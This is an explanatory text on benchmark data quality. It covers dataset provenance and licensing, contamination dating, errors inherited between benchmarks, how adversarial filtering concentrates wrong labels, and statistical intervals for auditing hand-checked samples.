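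### Provenance in Croissant 1.1

Croissant, the metadata format that NeurIPS requires, adopted PROV-O in version 1.1. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind Croissant, announced this version in February 2026. The stated aim of the change is to allow "chain-of-custody checks", in which an auditor could trace a dataset back through its sources and processing steps.

MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) lets builders attach provenance at several levels. They can record that a whole dataset derives from another; the specification's example is ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures. They can name the web crawl that produced a file and the time the crawl ended, or the program that generated a field, such as all the labels. They can also link each label to the person who gave it. This last level would be the most useful for an audit, because if one annotator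 misunderstood a category, the auditor could find everything that person labelled. It also means storing information about individual workers, such as the age and gender included in the specification's example.

The Croissant format requires a valid file to state a licence and a publication date, among other things, but it only recommends including provenance and hashes. MLCommons counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, but hosting sites generate much of that metadata automatically, so the count doesn't show how many datasets have a useful provenance record. Even a completed field may be useless. In the specification's opening example, the two values given as SHA-256 hashes have 32 characters each instead of 64. They are probably illustrations, but a program that checked the real files against them would report a mismatch.

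### How trails break

The most familiar problem is a dead link, which occurs when a site closes or reorganises its pages. A changed page is in one way worse, because the link still works and the reader may not notice that a teacher has corrected the answer key or swapped a question. A stored copy solves both problems. A hash can only reveal that a page has changed, and this works only if the builders hashed the page itself and it has no advertisements or other parts that change on every visit.

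Missing licences make dead links harder to guard against. If nobody has declared a licence, the rights holder keeps full copyright by default, so a cautious builder will publish links rather than copies. From 2023 onwards, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI training data, reported that many datasets lacked explicit licence documentation and that hosting sites sometimes labelled datasets more permissively than their creators intended (summarised in Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*).

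Later counts suggest that the problem persists. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 74.7 percent of Hugging Face datasets have no recognisable licence tag. It also traces 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. A popular dataset appears in thousands of chains, so this figure measures how many chains are affected, not how many datasets lack a licence. The 1,000-class version of ImageNet, for example, has no declared licence, yet 208 of the 243 models in the study that were trained on it have one. The study could cover only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face, and the rest may be better or worse.

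A declared licence can also be wrong. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Whoever attached that licence had no right to grant it. The most common fault is less serious and consists of leaving out the licence text. When Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked 1,015 datasets declared to have permissive licences, 96.5 percent did not include the full text, which such licences require. This makes users' legal position uncertain, but it does not suggest that the creators objected to reuse. None of these licensing faults affects whether a benchmark's labels are correct.

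Reposting can also make an item's source hard to trace. People copy photographs and exam questions from site to site without naming the original, so a builder may accurately record the address of a copy. The recorded author and licence may then belong to the person who reposted the item. PROV-O has a relation called "hadPrimarySource" for the original, but a builder who never found the original cannot fill it in.

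In other cases the builders never recorded the source. MMLU's documentation is thin, so Gema and colleagues searched for the original questions themselves and found them where they could. The originals often helped explain the errors. For example, some chemistry questions ran over several lines in the original, and a faulty conversion had turned the end of the question into option A and dropped option D. For some wrongly copied answers, though, they found no cause. In PROV-O's terms, they could recover both entities, the original and the copy, but not the activity that connected them, so they couldn't tell which other questions the same mistake had affected.

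Finding the source doesn't always establish whether the answer is correct either. For an MMLU question about how corrupt Ethiopians considered their political parties in 2013, the statistics site Our World in Data seemed to support the benchmark's answer, but a Transparency International survey contradicted it.

Collections assembled from hundreds of other datasets are especially prone to this loss. Longpre and colleagues observe that the original provenance often disappears when builders bundle datasets, because there is no standard place to keep it. They concluded in 2024 that no complete system for data provenance existed. Croissant 1.1 supplies some of the missing structure, but it can't restore provenance that nobody recorded.

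### What dates show about contamination

Dates matter most for judging contamination, which is the presence of test items, or near copies of them, in a model's training data. A model can't have trained on a question first written after its training data ended. For example, training data that ends in March can't contain the questions from an exam written in May, unless the examination board reused old ones.

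A retrieval date is much weaker evidence. If a builder downloads a question in May and the model's training data ends in March, the question could still be in that data, because it may have been online for ten years. The date on the page is not conclusive either, since an earlier copy may exist elsewhere, and people may have discussed the answer on a forum before the benchmark's builders saw the question. Any date a builder finds therefore shows only that the question had been published by then, while contamination depends on when it was first published.

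In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the ancestry of datasets used to train language models. A dataset often appears on Hugging Face before or after its paper, so they used the earlier of the two dates. They also used these dates, which are good for ruling out false links, to delete any link whose source was newer than the dataset supposedly derived from it.

Their AI agents read papers, code repositories and blog posts, since the information was scattered across all three, and people reviewed the uncertain cases. Starting from 83 popular datasets, they found 430 datasets with 971 links between them. They also found benchmark items in datasets whose documentation gave no hint of them. Caco-1.3M, a training set, contains 37.95 percent of the items in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark. Caco-1.3M's builders had not included Omni-Math themselves, but one of their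 sources contained items from it. In total, 19 datasets contained items from benchmarks, including SciBench. A developer therefore cannot rule out contamination just because a training set's list of sources includes no benchmark.

Agreement with wrong labels can also suggest that a model has memorised a benchmark. A model that answers 209.1 metres to the question about the hawk may have done the calculation, but the wrong label, 198.7, is a more suspicious answer because a correct calculation wouldn't produce it. Land and Bikel measured how often models agree with labels that their statistical detector had flagged as wrong. On benchmarks of this type, one reward model (a system that scores other models' responses) agreed with 78 percent of the flagged labels, compared with 38 percent for its peers. Its developers had trained it on 40 million comparisons from public datasets, some of which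 may overlap with the benchmarks. But they have not released that training data, and a model can agree with a wrong label for other reasons, such as favouring short answers as the benchmark's builders did. Gema and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two MMLU subjects, law and formal logic, where models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. They too treat this as possible evidence of memorisation rather than proof.

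### Errors that pass from one benchmark to the next

Builders often make a new benchmark from an old one because writing questions is expensive. If they don't check the old labels, they copy any errors. For example, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, includes a question about how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The recorded answer is 150, but the right answer is 240. GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version, copied the answer key and took its wrong options from the mistakes of 60 language models. Its options don't include 240, so a model that works out the right answer cannot choose it.

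Land and Bikel confirmed only three faulty items among GSM-MC's 1,317 questions, all inherited, so inherited errors have little effect there. They can have more when a builder makes several items from one. RM-Bench, another test for reward models, uses each response in three styles, so a wrong label in the source spreads to all the variants.

Conversion can also introduce a fault into a sound item. One MMLU question is about the most common way a virus kills a cell, and the keyed answer is that the virus induces the cell to destroy itself. That answer was defensible among the original four options. For MMLU-Pro, a language model added more options, including that the cell bursts as the virus multiplies, which textbooks cite just as often. Checking the source label would not have revealed the fault, because it lies in the new option.

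The evidence on ImageNet's descendants is less direct. Some, such as ImageNet-C, reuse the original pictures and so copy every wrong label. Others apply ImageNet's classes to new pictures. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six of these by taking the pictures on which two very different models agreed and comparing the models' answer with the label. On ImageNet, the models' answer differed from the researchers' corrected label for about 2 to 5 percent of such pictures, depending on which classes they included. On the six newer sets, it differed from the recorded label for 5 to 15 percent, or 1.7 to 5.8 times as often. Volkov and colleagues attribute the higher rates to wrong labels and conclude that the newer sets "inherit and amplify" ImageNet's errors.

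That conclusion depends on the two models being equally reliable on both kinds of picture. The assumption is plausible for ImageNetV2, where the rate rose from 4.7 to 11.2 percent, because its builders repeated the original procedure with new photographs. It is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which has the highest ratio, because its builders chose photographs that a classifier got wrong, and two models may well make the same mistake on such pictures. Since the pictures are new, the sets can't have inherited individual labels from ImageNet. They do share its list of classes, including pairs that overlap, and ImageNetV2 also shares its way of collecting images.

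### Versions and corrections

When somebody finds an error, the maintainers can release a new version. Croissant recommends a version number for the dataset and a hash for each file. It calls for a new number when existing data changes, so correcting a label should produce a new version. Datasets that grow every day don't need a new number for each day's additions. The old version has to stay available so that others can repeat earlier results, and anyone who publishes a score has to state which version they used.

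Users can see from a version number and a new hash that something has changed, but not what. A useful correction notice would identify the item by a permanent number, give the old and new labels, and cite the evidence, such as the worked integral or the biologist's photograph. Volkov and colleagues have published their ImageNet annotations with a tool through which anyone can suggest corrections, so people at least have somewhere to submit such evidence.

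The notice also has to reach the benchmarks that copied the item, but PROV-O's "wasDerivedFrom" link leads from the copy to the source, so MMLU-Pro's maintainers can't tell from their own record who has copied question 8762. Someone would have to gather the records of many benchmarks and read the links in reverse. The family tree that Li and colleagues built for training sets suggests that this is feasible even with messy documentation, but it would work far better if builders recorded the number and version of every item they copied.

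Even then, maintainers could not apply every correction automatically. They can fix the hawk question in MMLU-Pro by changing its key from B to F. In JudgeBench, they have to remove the pair of responses, because both answers, 198.7 and 202.7 metres, are wrong. The apples question in GSM-MC needs a new option before it can have a correct key. Land and Bikel advise rechecking the source labels before converting them, which for the apples question would have taken one multiplication.

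## How does automatic filtering change what a benchmark contains?

Builders who collect benchmark items from the web usually discard most of them, largely with automatic filters. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with about 3 million unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept 500. The filtering rules shaped that benchmark at least as much as the choice of source did, and nobody could work out those rules from the 500 questions alone.

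### Language, quality and duplicates

A language filter scores how likely each text is to be in the wanted language and deletes texts that score below a threshold. It often removes more than all the other filters combined. *OnePred* (2026) describes a benchmark for predicting what a chatbot user will ask next. Its builders took about 3.2 million samples from WildChat, a multilingual collection of conversations, and their first stage removed 95.4 percent, mainly because they kept only English. Thresholds also matter within a language. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) warns that a filter for Dutch may give Dutch dialects lower scores.

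Quality filters mostly apply simple rules about the surface features of a text. Much of what is known about them comes from people who build training data, who use the same rules on a larger scale. For example, *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) deletes any document with fewer than 50 words. But "quality" has no standard meaning. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) applies two well-known sets of rules to the same documents, and one removes about 20 percent while the other removes about 43 percent. Readers therefore learn very little about what was removed if a builder writes only "we applied a quality filter".

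These rules can remove an especially large share of specialist material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), common rules would remove 80 to 88 percent of the text in its web collections on science, code and mathematics. *CuraWeb* (2026) attributes the problem to thresholds set using general web text. Its builders dropped a rule about typical word length, for instance, because it misclassified technical texts with many short words. A benchmark builder who applied the standard rules to mathematics questions could lose the ones with the most formulas.

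To find near copies, a program can cut each text into short overlapping sequences and calculate the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sequences that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two texts have 40 sequences each and share 30, they have 50 distinct sequences between them, so their similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. *PaliBench* (2026), a translation benchmark made from Buddhist scriptures, used this measure to remove 174 of 1,874 passages. The scriptures repeat set formulas on purpose, so the filtering made the benchmark less repetitive than its source texts. Removing repetition is reasonable for a test, but readers need to know it was done.

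### What a curation log has to state

A curation log lists the filters in the order in which they ran. For each one, it gives the rule, the threshold and the number of items removed. Nie and colleagues published most of what a reader would want:

| Stage | Rules and thresholds | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites | About 3 million |
| Fixed rules | At least two years old; at least 200 to 2,000 views and 5 to 75 net upvotes, depending on the site; in the site's top 10 percent by votes; no answers at all | 33,916 |
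| Language models | Three out of three judgements that the question is well defined, solvable in principle and objective; at most a 40 percent estimated chance that a model's answer is right, and 70 percent that an expert could solve it | 7,685 |
| People | Reviewers' discretion, or simply the top-ranked questions on many sites | 500 |

The table shows that the benchmark favours old and popular questions. The last row is the least informative because the builders kept surplus questions in reserve, so the drop from 7,685 to 500 doesn't mean that people rejected 7,185 questions. Nie and colleagues also report that the language-model stage cut the estimated chance of an expert solving a question from 77.8 to 32.2 percent. But the same model, o4-mini, supplied the scores for both the filter and this comparison, so part of the drop is an automatic result of the filtering.

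Removal counts are easy to misread. The PaliBench log gives five reasons for removing passages, with counts that add up to 3,449, but the filters removed only 2,129 passages because, according to the log, the reasons overlap. The order of the filters also affects the figures. In *FLUX* (2026), a set of quality rules removed 1.37 percent of the original text, but this was about 7 percent of the text that reached them, because the language filter had already removed 81 percent. It helps to give both figures, as *Essential-Web v1.0* does. Its quality filters removed 32.1 percent of the documents that reached them, which brought the total removed to 90.5 percent.

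Even exact counts don't show that a rule removed the right things. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) cautions that its removal counts describe the filter as it ran, "not the causal value of each filter". To judge a rule, somebody has to read some of what it deleted. The GPT-NL builders looked at texts near each threshold before choosing it, and the CuraWeb builders measured each rule's precision on a sample checked by people. Benchmark builders could do the same and publish a sample of the rejected text with the log.

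### Keeping what models get wrong

When the best models all score close to 100 percent, a benchmark no longer separates them. Builders often respond by keeping only the items that current models fail.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A in this way. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding classes that tend to overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". They downloaded photographs from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users label their own pictures of wildlife. Two versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, classified ten crops of each photograph. The team deleted the photograph if either version got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed each confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, graduate students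 who had memorised the classes picked clear photographs of a single object. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the classifier filter, 1,452 were shortlisted and the students chose 80. The benchmark has 7,500 photographs.

For *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took pictures from ImageNet and several related datasets. They kept a picture only if CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, misclassified all 324 zoomed versions of it. This left 13,925 pictures, from which the team removed 295 that were obviously faulty, such as an all-black image labelled "great white shark". One team member flagged 3,133 of the rest as ambiguous, and the team removed 2,280 of these after 41 students reviewed them. They also removed 370 pictures from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which left 10,980.

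A model can fail an item because the item is hard or because the label is wrong. A classifier that answers "sidewinder" for the Utah biologist's snake is right, but it is marked wrong because ImageNet's original label is "Saharan horned viper". If every good classifier recognises the sidewinder, they are all marked wrong, and the picture looks very hard.

### Guo's measurement

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often this happens. Volkov and colleagues had already relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so Guo could run any failure filter on them and count the wrong labels among the images it kept. A label counts as wrong if the relabellers found no object of that class in the picture. Excluding the 2 percent of images the relabellers were unsure about, 11.1 percent of all labels are wrong by this rule.

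Guo used 103 public classifiers. The main group consists of 66 classifiers trained with ImageNet labels, all of which misclassify the same 1,892 images. Of these images, 1,833 have a clear relabelling, and the original label is wrong for 61 percent of those.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose there are N items and a share π of them have wrong labels, so there are πN wrong labels at the start. If a share c of the wrongly labelled items survive the filter, πcN wrong labels remain. If a share f of all items survive, there are fN survivors. The share of wrong labels among the survivors, θ, is therefore:

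$$\theta=\frac{\pi c N}{fN}=\frac{\pi c}{f}$$

With Guo's figures, the numbers come out roughly as follows:

| | Wrong label | Correct label | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 5,410 | 43,502 | 48,912 |
| After the filter | about 1,118 | about 715 | 1,833 |
| Share that survives | 20.7% | 1.6% | 3.7% |

$$\theta\approx\frac{0.111\times0.207}{0.0375}\approx0.61$$

The filter removes nearly four-fifths of the wrong labels, but the error rate still rises because the filter removes an even larger share of the correctly labelled images. The same will happen with any filter that removes a larger share of correct labels than of wrong ones.

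A further 26 percent of the survivors have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have failed by naming one of the others. Only 11 percent are correctly labelled pictures of one object that none of the 66 classifiers can name, which is presumably what the builder of a hard benchmark wants. These figures depend on who did the relabelling. An earlier relabelling called ReaL, which disagrees with the newer one on 14 percent of the images, gives 15.7 percent wrong labels overall and 69 percent among the survivors. The exact rates are uncertain, but under both relabellings the share of wrong labels is much higher among the survivors than overall.

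### Stricter filters and new images

Mild filters have a smaller effect. If a single ResNet-50 has to fail, about a quarter of the images survive and 28 percent of them have wrong labels. Guo found that the rate climbs along roughly one curve as filters get stricter, whether the builder adds models or adds attempts per model. (Zooming, as in ImageNet-Hard, raises it more slowly.) The fitted curve is approximately:

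$$\theta\approx1.30\,\pi f^{-0.47}$$

Each time the number of images that survive a filter halves, the error rate rises by a factor of about 1.4. For example, the benchmark ImageNet-D keeps only computer-generated pictures that four models fail. When Guo applied the same rule to ImageNet's validation images, 10.8 percent survived. The formula gives an error rate of about 41 percent for these images, and the measured rate was 41.4 percent. For filters made from 36 classifiers not used to fit the formula, it was off by about 2.5 percentage points on average.

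The curve was less accurate on new images. It predicted that 46 percent of the newer photographs in ImageNetV2 that all 66 classifiers missed would have wrong labels, but 67 percent did. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8 percent of the test labels are wrong, yet the strictest filters left between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. The curve is useful as a warning, but builders would need to label some of the images left after filtering before using it to estimate the errors in a new collection.

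### Why ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A differ

Running a benchmark's filter on other images doesn't show how good the released benchmark is, because its builders also had people check the results. Guo therefore examined two released benchmarks directly.

About half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look up 5,464 of its pictures in the relabelling. For 32 percent of them, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is correct. One annotator labelled 200 pictures from the other half without seeing any model's answer, and judged the benchmark's labels to be wrong for 41 percent of the 143 decidable pictures. Taesiri and colleagues estimated 14.7 percent label noise but don't explain how, so the figures are hard to compare.

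ImageNet-A is the counterexample. The same annotator found wrong labels in 10 percent of the 140 ImageNet-A pictures they could decide on, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. This evidence is rather thin because the annotator was unsure about another 60 pictures, and depending on those, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent. Even 37 percent is far below the 60 percent that the curve predicts for such a strict filter.

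Part of the explanation is that the filter let the classifier choose among only 200 classes. Guo ran ImageNet-A's rule with one ResNet-50 on the 10,000 validation images from those classes, 6.5 percent of which have wrong labels. When the classifier could choose among all 1,000 classes, the filter kept 6.9 percent of the images, and 28 percent of those were mislabelled. With 200 classes, it kept 2.3 percent, and 24 percent of those were mislabelled. A classifier that can't choose the other 800 classes disagrees with the given label less often, whether that label is right or wrong. The restriction therefore makes the filter keep fewer images without making it better at separating wrong labels from correct ones. In the formula, c and f shrink together, so θ hardly changes.

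This explains only part of the difference, because 24 percent is still nearly four times the starting rate. The students' selection probably accounts for much of the rest. They picked 80 dragonflies from 1,452, whereas ImageNet-Hard kept any picture that nobody flagged, including more than 10,000 that one person had checked. The sources may also matter, since people who post dragonflies on iNaturalist tend to know a lot about them. Guo's test left out both the students and the new sources, so nobody has measured how much either contributed.

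AdVQA, a benchmark of questions about pictures, also suggests that human selection helps. Its questions were meant to fool models, yet annotators disagreed about the answer to only 10.5 percent of them, compared with 19.2 percent in VQA v2, an ordinary benchmark of the same kind. This may be because AdVQA's builders had other people check that each question was answerable, but Guo had expected more disagreement and thought of this explanation only after seeing the result.

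### Exam questions and programming tasks

A filter that keeps the questions models fail also collects questions with wrong recorded answers or faulty scoring. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong language model, got wrong on every attempt. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the question or its recorded answer was faulty in 86 of 98 cases, and the model had made a real mistake in only 8. In UGPhysics, which draws on existing undergraduate exercises, 18 of 22 were faulty. In two other benchmarks, the scoring program was the main cause of the failures. For example, it gave no credit for P/(3√6), which equals the recorded answer, √6P/18.

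Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-written questions that models had to fail before the builders would accept them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of its 2,500 questions as sound without changes, though they classed another 689 as uncertain. OpenAI reviewed 138 programming tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection from SWE-bench. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them.

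None of these audits checked a comparable sample of questions that models got right, so they can't show how much selecting the questions models got wrong raises the share of faulty ones. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the increase can at least be bounded. Of the 98 questions that models got wrong, 88 percent were faulty. Even if the other 104 questions were all sound, 43 percent of the full set would be faulty, so the selection at most roughly doubled the share. The share in the full set was already very high, perhaps because the questions had already been through a difficulty filter.

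Some faults make tasks easier to pass, so a difficulty filter would tend to delete those tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Some of these have tests that miss part of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

### The effect on scores and rankings

Guo also scored all 103 classifiers on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard with corrected answers. If the corrected classes count as right in addition to the old label, the best classifier's score rises from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. This scoring is generous because it still counts wrong labels as right. If only the corrected classes count, the same classifier's score on pictures that show at least one ImageNet class goes from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, which could be due to chance. The classifier gains credit for some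 right answers but loses credit for answers that had matched a wrong label.

Rankings changed little under the stricter scoring. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.93, so only 3 or 4 percent of pairs of classifiers swapped places. No classifier in the top ten moved more than two places. Presumably nearly every classifier loses a point when a label is plainly wrong, so the order stays much the same. A developer can therefore still learn something about which classifier is best from ImageNet-Hard, but would be misled by taking every failure as a sign of a hard picture.

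The choice of filter model can distort rankings too, even if every label is right. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered language benchmarks with various models and got different rankings. A model never moved up when it and the filter came from the same pretrained model. On ImageNet-Hard, the version of CLIP used for filtering ranks last of the 103 classifiers. On the ImageNet half, it rises only to 101st when corrected answers also count. The benchmark's builders selected the pictures that this model gets wrong, so its score is a poor measure of how good it is. Readers can allow for this only if the builders record the filter model in the log.

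### What builders can do about it

Taesiri and colleagues documented their filter well. They stated its rule, gave a count for nearly every step and warned that wrong labels remained. This documentation didn't correct any labels, but as with ImageNet's voting procedure, it let an outsider repeat the process and measure the remaining errors.

Guo asks builders to run their filter on a relabelled set before release and report the error rate among the items it keeps. If the filter restricts the possible answers, they should also run it with all answers allowed. Developers should report scores on corrected labels next to the original ones, and the maintainers of existing benchmarks should publish corrected answers. A new kind of material may have no relabelled set, in which case someone has to check a sample of the items the filter keeps.

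A less laborious approach is to check the items that models fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how language models handle statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly and compared it with the original exam. This revealed two wrong answers in the answer key of a high-school exam with 25 such questions. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on a picture or referred to another question.

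Checking every image that survives the filter gives a smaller but much better benchmark. ImageNet's validation set has 5,735 images that at least 50 of Guo's 66 classifiers get wrong, and both relabellings confirm that 444 of these show only the labelled object. The 36 classifiers that took no part in the filtering average 22 percent accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44 percent on the 444, compared with 79 percent on the whole validation set. The verified images are still hard, but at this rate a builder who wanted 5,000 of them would have to check about 65,000 images that survived the filter.

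## What does checking a sample by hand establish?

Checking every item by hand is expensive, so most builders check a sample and judge the whole benchmark by it. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) examined the statistics of such checks in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. They found only a few papers that gave an error rate, and those papers gave no margin of error and no reason for the sample size. These omissions matter because a small sample can contain no errors even when many of the benchmark's labels are wrong.

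### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a checker draws 100 items at random from a large benchmark and finds no wrong labels. If 1 percent of the benchmark's labels are wrong, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent, so a clean sample would not be surprising. If 5 percent are wrong, the chance is only 0.6 percent.

Statisticians usually draw the line at the error rate p for which a clean sample of n items would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

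$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. This p is the 95 percent upper limit on the error rate.

| Items checked, all sound | Upper limit | Rule of thumb, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

So a sample of 100 items with no errors is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent in the benchmark. The "95 percent" describes the method, not this particular benchmark. Someone who repeatedly sets limits this way will set them too low at most 5 percent of the time.

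The size of the benchmark hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. The limit is 3 percent whether there are 5,000 or 5 million other items, although 3 percent of 5 million is 150,000 wrong labels. The limit is tighter when the sample covers most of the benchmark. If a checker checks 100 of a benchmark's 120 items and finds no errors, any errors must be among the other 20. If there were two errors, the chance of both being there would be only 2.7 percent, so the upper limit is one error, or 0.8 percent of the benchmark. This calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing items without putting them back. Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the simpler binomial formula is good enough when the sample is less than a tenth of the set.

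### When the sample contains errors

*CausalDriveBench*, by Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), has 7,285 questions about why a car in a recorded street scene behaves as it does. A language model worked out what was influencing the car in each scene, people corrected its work, and a language model then wrote the questions and answers. To check the result, the team drew 365 questions at random. An annotator who had not previously reviewed the scene answered each question without seeing the recorded answer. The annotator's answer differed from the recorded one for 3 questions, or 0.82 percent.

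Many textbooks would put a margin around this figure with the Wald interval:

$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed error rate. The interval runs from −0.10 to 1.75 percent, but an error rate can't be negative. The formula is even worse when the sample contains no errors, because the margin shrinks to zero and a sample of only ten items would imply that the whole benchmark is free of errors. Klie and colleagues strongly advise against using the formula, since builders expect low error rates and it works badly near zero.

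Chembu and colleagues used the Wilson interval instead. It contains every true error rate at which the observed result would not be surprising, and it works out the expected spread separately for each of those rates:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

With 3 errors in 365, this becomes:

$$\frac{0.01348\pm0.01065}{1.01053}\quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.28\%\text{ to }2.39\%$$

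In the whole benchmark, that means between 20 and 174 wrong answers. The team also tested whether the true error rate could be 5 percent or more and rejected this, which is reasonable if we consider only random sampling error.

Another option is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its upper end is the error rate at which 3 or fewer errors would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more would. For CausalDriveBench it runs from 0.17 to 2.38 percent. The interval tends to be slightly wider than necessary, but its coverage never falls below the stated 95 percent. Because it allows 2.5 percent on each side, its upper limit for a sample with no errors is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, so it helps if builders state which kind of limit they used. Klie and colleagues recommend building the same kind of interval from the hypergeometric distribution,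 because binomial intervals can give wrong answers when checkers never draw the same item twice. The difference is small when the sample is only 5 percent of the items.

### A low overall rate can hide a bad category

CausalDriveBench has 18 types of question. If one type has 360 questions, a 5 percent sample includes about 18 of them. Even if all 18 are right, up to 15 percent of that type, or about 55 questions, could be wrong. A developer who wants to know whether a model is weak at that type of question would learn little from the 2.39 percent limit for the whole benchmark.

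If the builder sets a separate limit for each type, each limit has a 5 percent chance of being too low, so with 18 types the chance that at least one is too low can reach 60 percent. To be 95 percent confident in all the limits at once, the builder can divide the 5 percent by 18. The limit for a type with 18 clean items then rises from 15 to 28 percent.

This matters more when errors are spread unevenly, as they often are. In RVL-CDIP, the error rate ranges from 1.5 percent for résumés to 31 percent for letters.

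Stratified sampling makes sure that no category is missed. The builder divides the benchmark into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Chembu and colleagues did this by question type and level of reasoning, in proportion to the size of each group, so they could simply divide the errors by the number of questions checked. A builder who wants to know more about a small group can draw extra items from it, but then has to weight the results:

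$$\hat p=\sum_h\frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Here N is the size of the benchmark, N_h is the size of group h, and p̂_h is the error rate found in that group. Suppose a benchmark has 9,000 questions in English and 1,000 in Swahili, and people check 200 of each. They find 2 errors in the English sample (1 percent) and 20 in the Swahili sample (10 percent). The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 percent. Pooling the two samples would give 22 errors in 400 questions, or 5.5 percent, which is far too high because Swahili questions make up half the sample but only a tenth of the benchmark.

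Items that share a source can share errors. CausalDriveBench has 850 scenes, with eight or nine questions each on average. If the team had picked 43 scenes and checked all their questions, they would also have had about 365 questions, but misunderstanding one scene could have caused errors in eight or nine of them. The result would have depended much more on luck, and the interval would have had to be wider. Drawing the questions individually avoids this.

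### How the items got into the sample

These formulas assume that people chose the items to check at random. In a convenience sample, they check whichever items are easiest to get, such as the first 100 in the file. In a web-derived benchmark, those may all come from one website, and no formula can correct for that because nobody knows how the other items differ.

Checking only suspicious items may be a good way to find errors, but it can't show how many remain. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on labels that AI models assign to job postings, describes an audit by Battaglia and colleagues. They drew 1,000 postings at random but read only the 26 that a classifier had marked as remote jobs, and nine of those were not remote. Because nobody read the other 974, the audit could not measure how many remote jobs the classifier had missed. If only 2 percent of the 974 were remote, the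 classifier would have missed about 19 remote jobs, more than the 17 it found. A benchmark builder who rechecks only the labels that a program doubts has the same problem, because any errors among the other labels go uncounted.

A random sample can also mislead if the checkers keep drawing new samples until one looks good and report only that one. Suppose that 5 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong. The builder checks 60 items and plans to announce an error rate below 5 percent if all 60 labels are correct. The chance of passing this check is 4.6 percent. If the builder draws 60 new items after each failure, up to five samples in all, the chance that one of them passes rises to 21 percent.

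The remedy is to fix the rule before starting. For builders who only need to decide whether a set is good enough, Klie and colleagues suggest acceptance sampling, a method used to inspect manufactured goods. For example, the builder might decide in advance to check 181 items and accept the set if at most 4 are wrong. A set with 5 percent errors would then pass at most 5 percent of the time, and a set with 1 percent errors about 96 percent of the time. In a variant called double sampling, the builder starts with a smaller sample and draws another only if the first result is borderline. The second sample doesn't weaken the guarantees because the plan accounts for it. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling can need up to 50 percent fewer checks than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees, but it doesn't provide an estimate of that rate.

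### Stopping at any time

Sometimes auditors can't tell in advance how many checks they will need. They can then use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid after every check. This lets them look at each result and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, though it usually takes more checks than a sample size fixed in advance.

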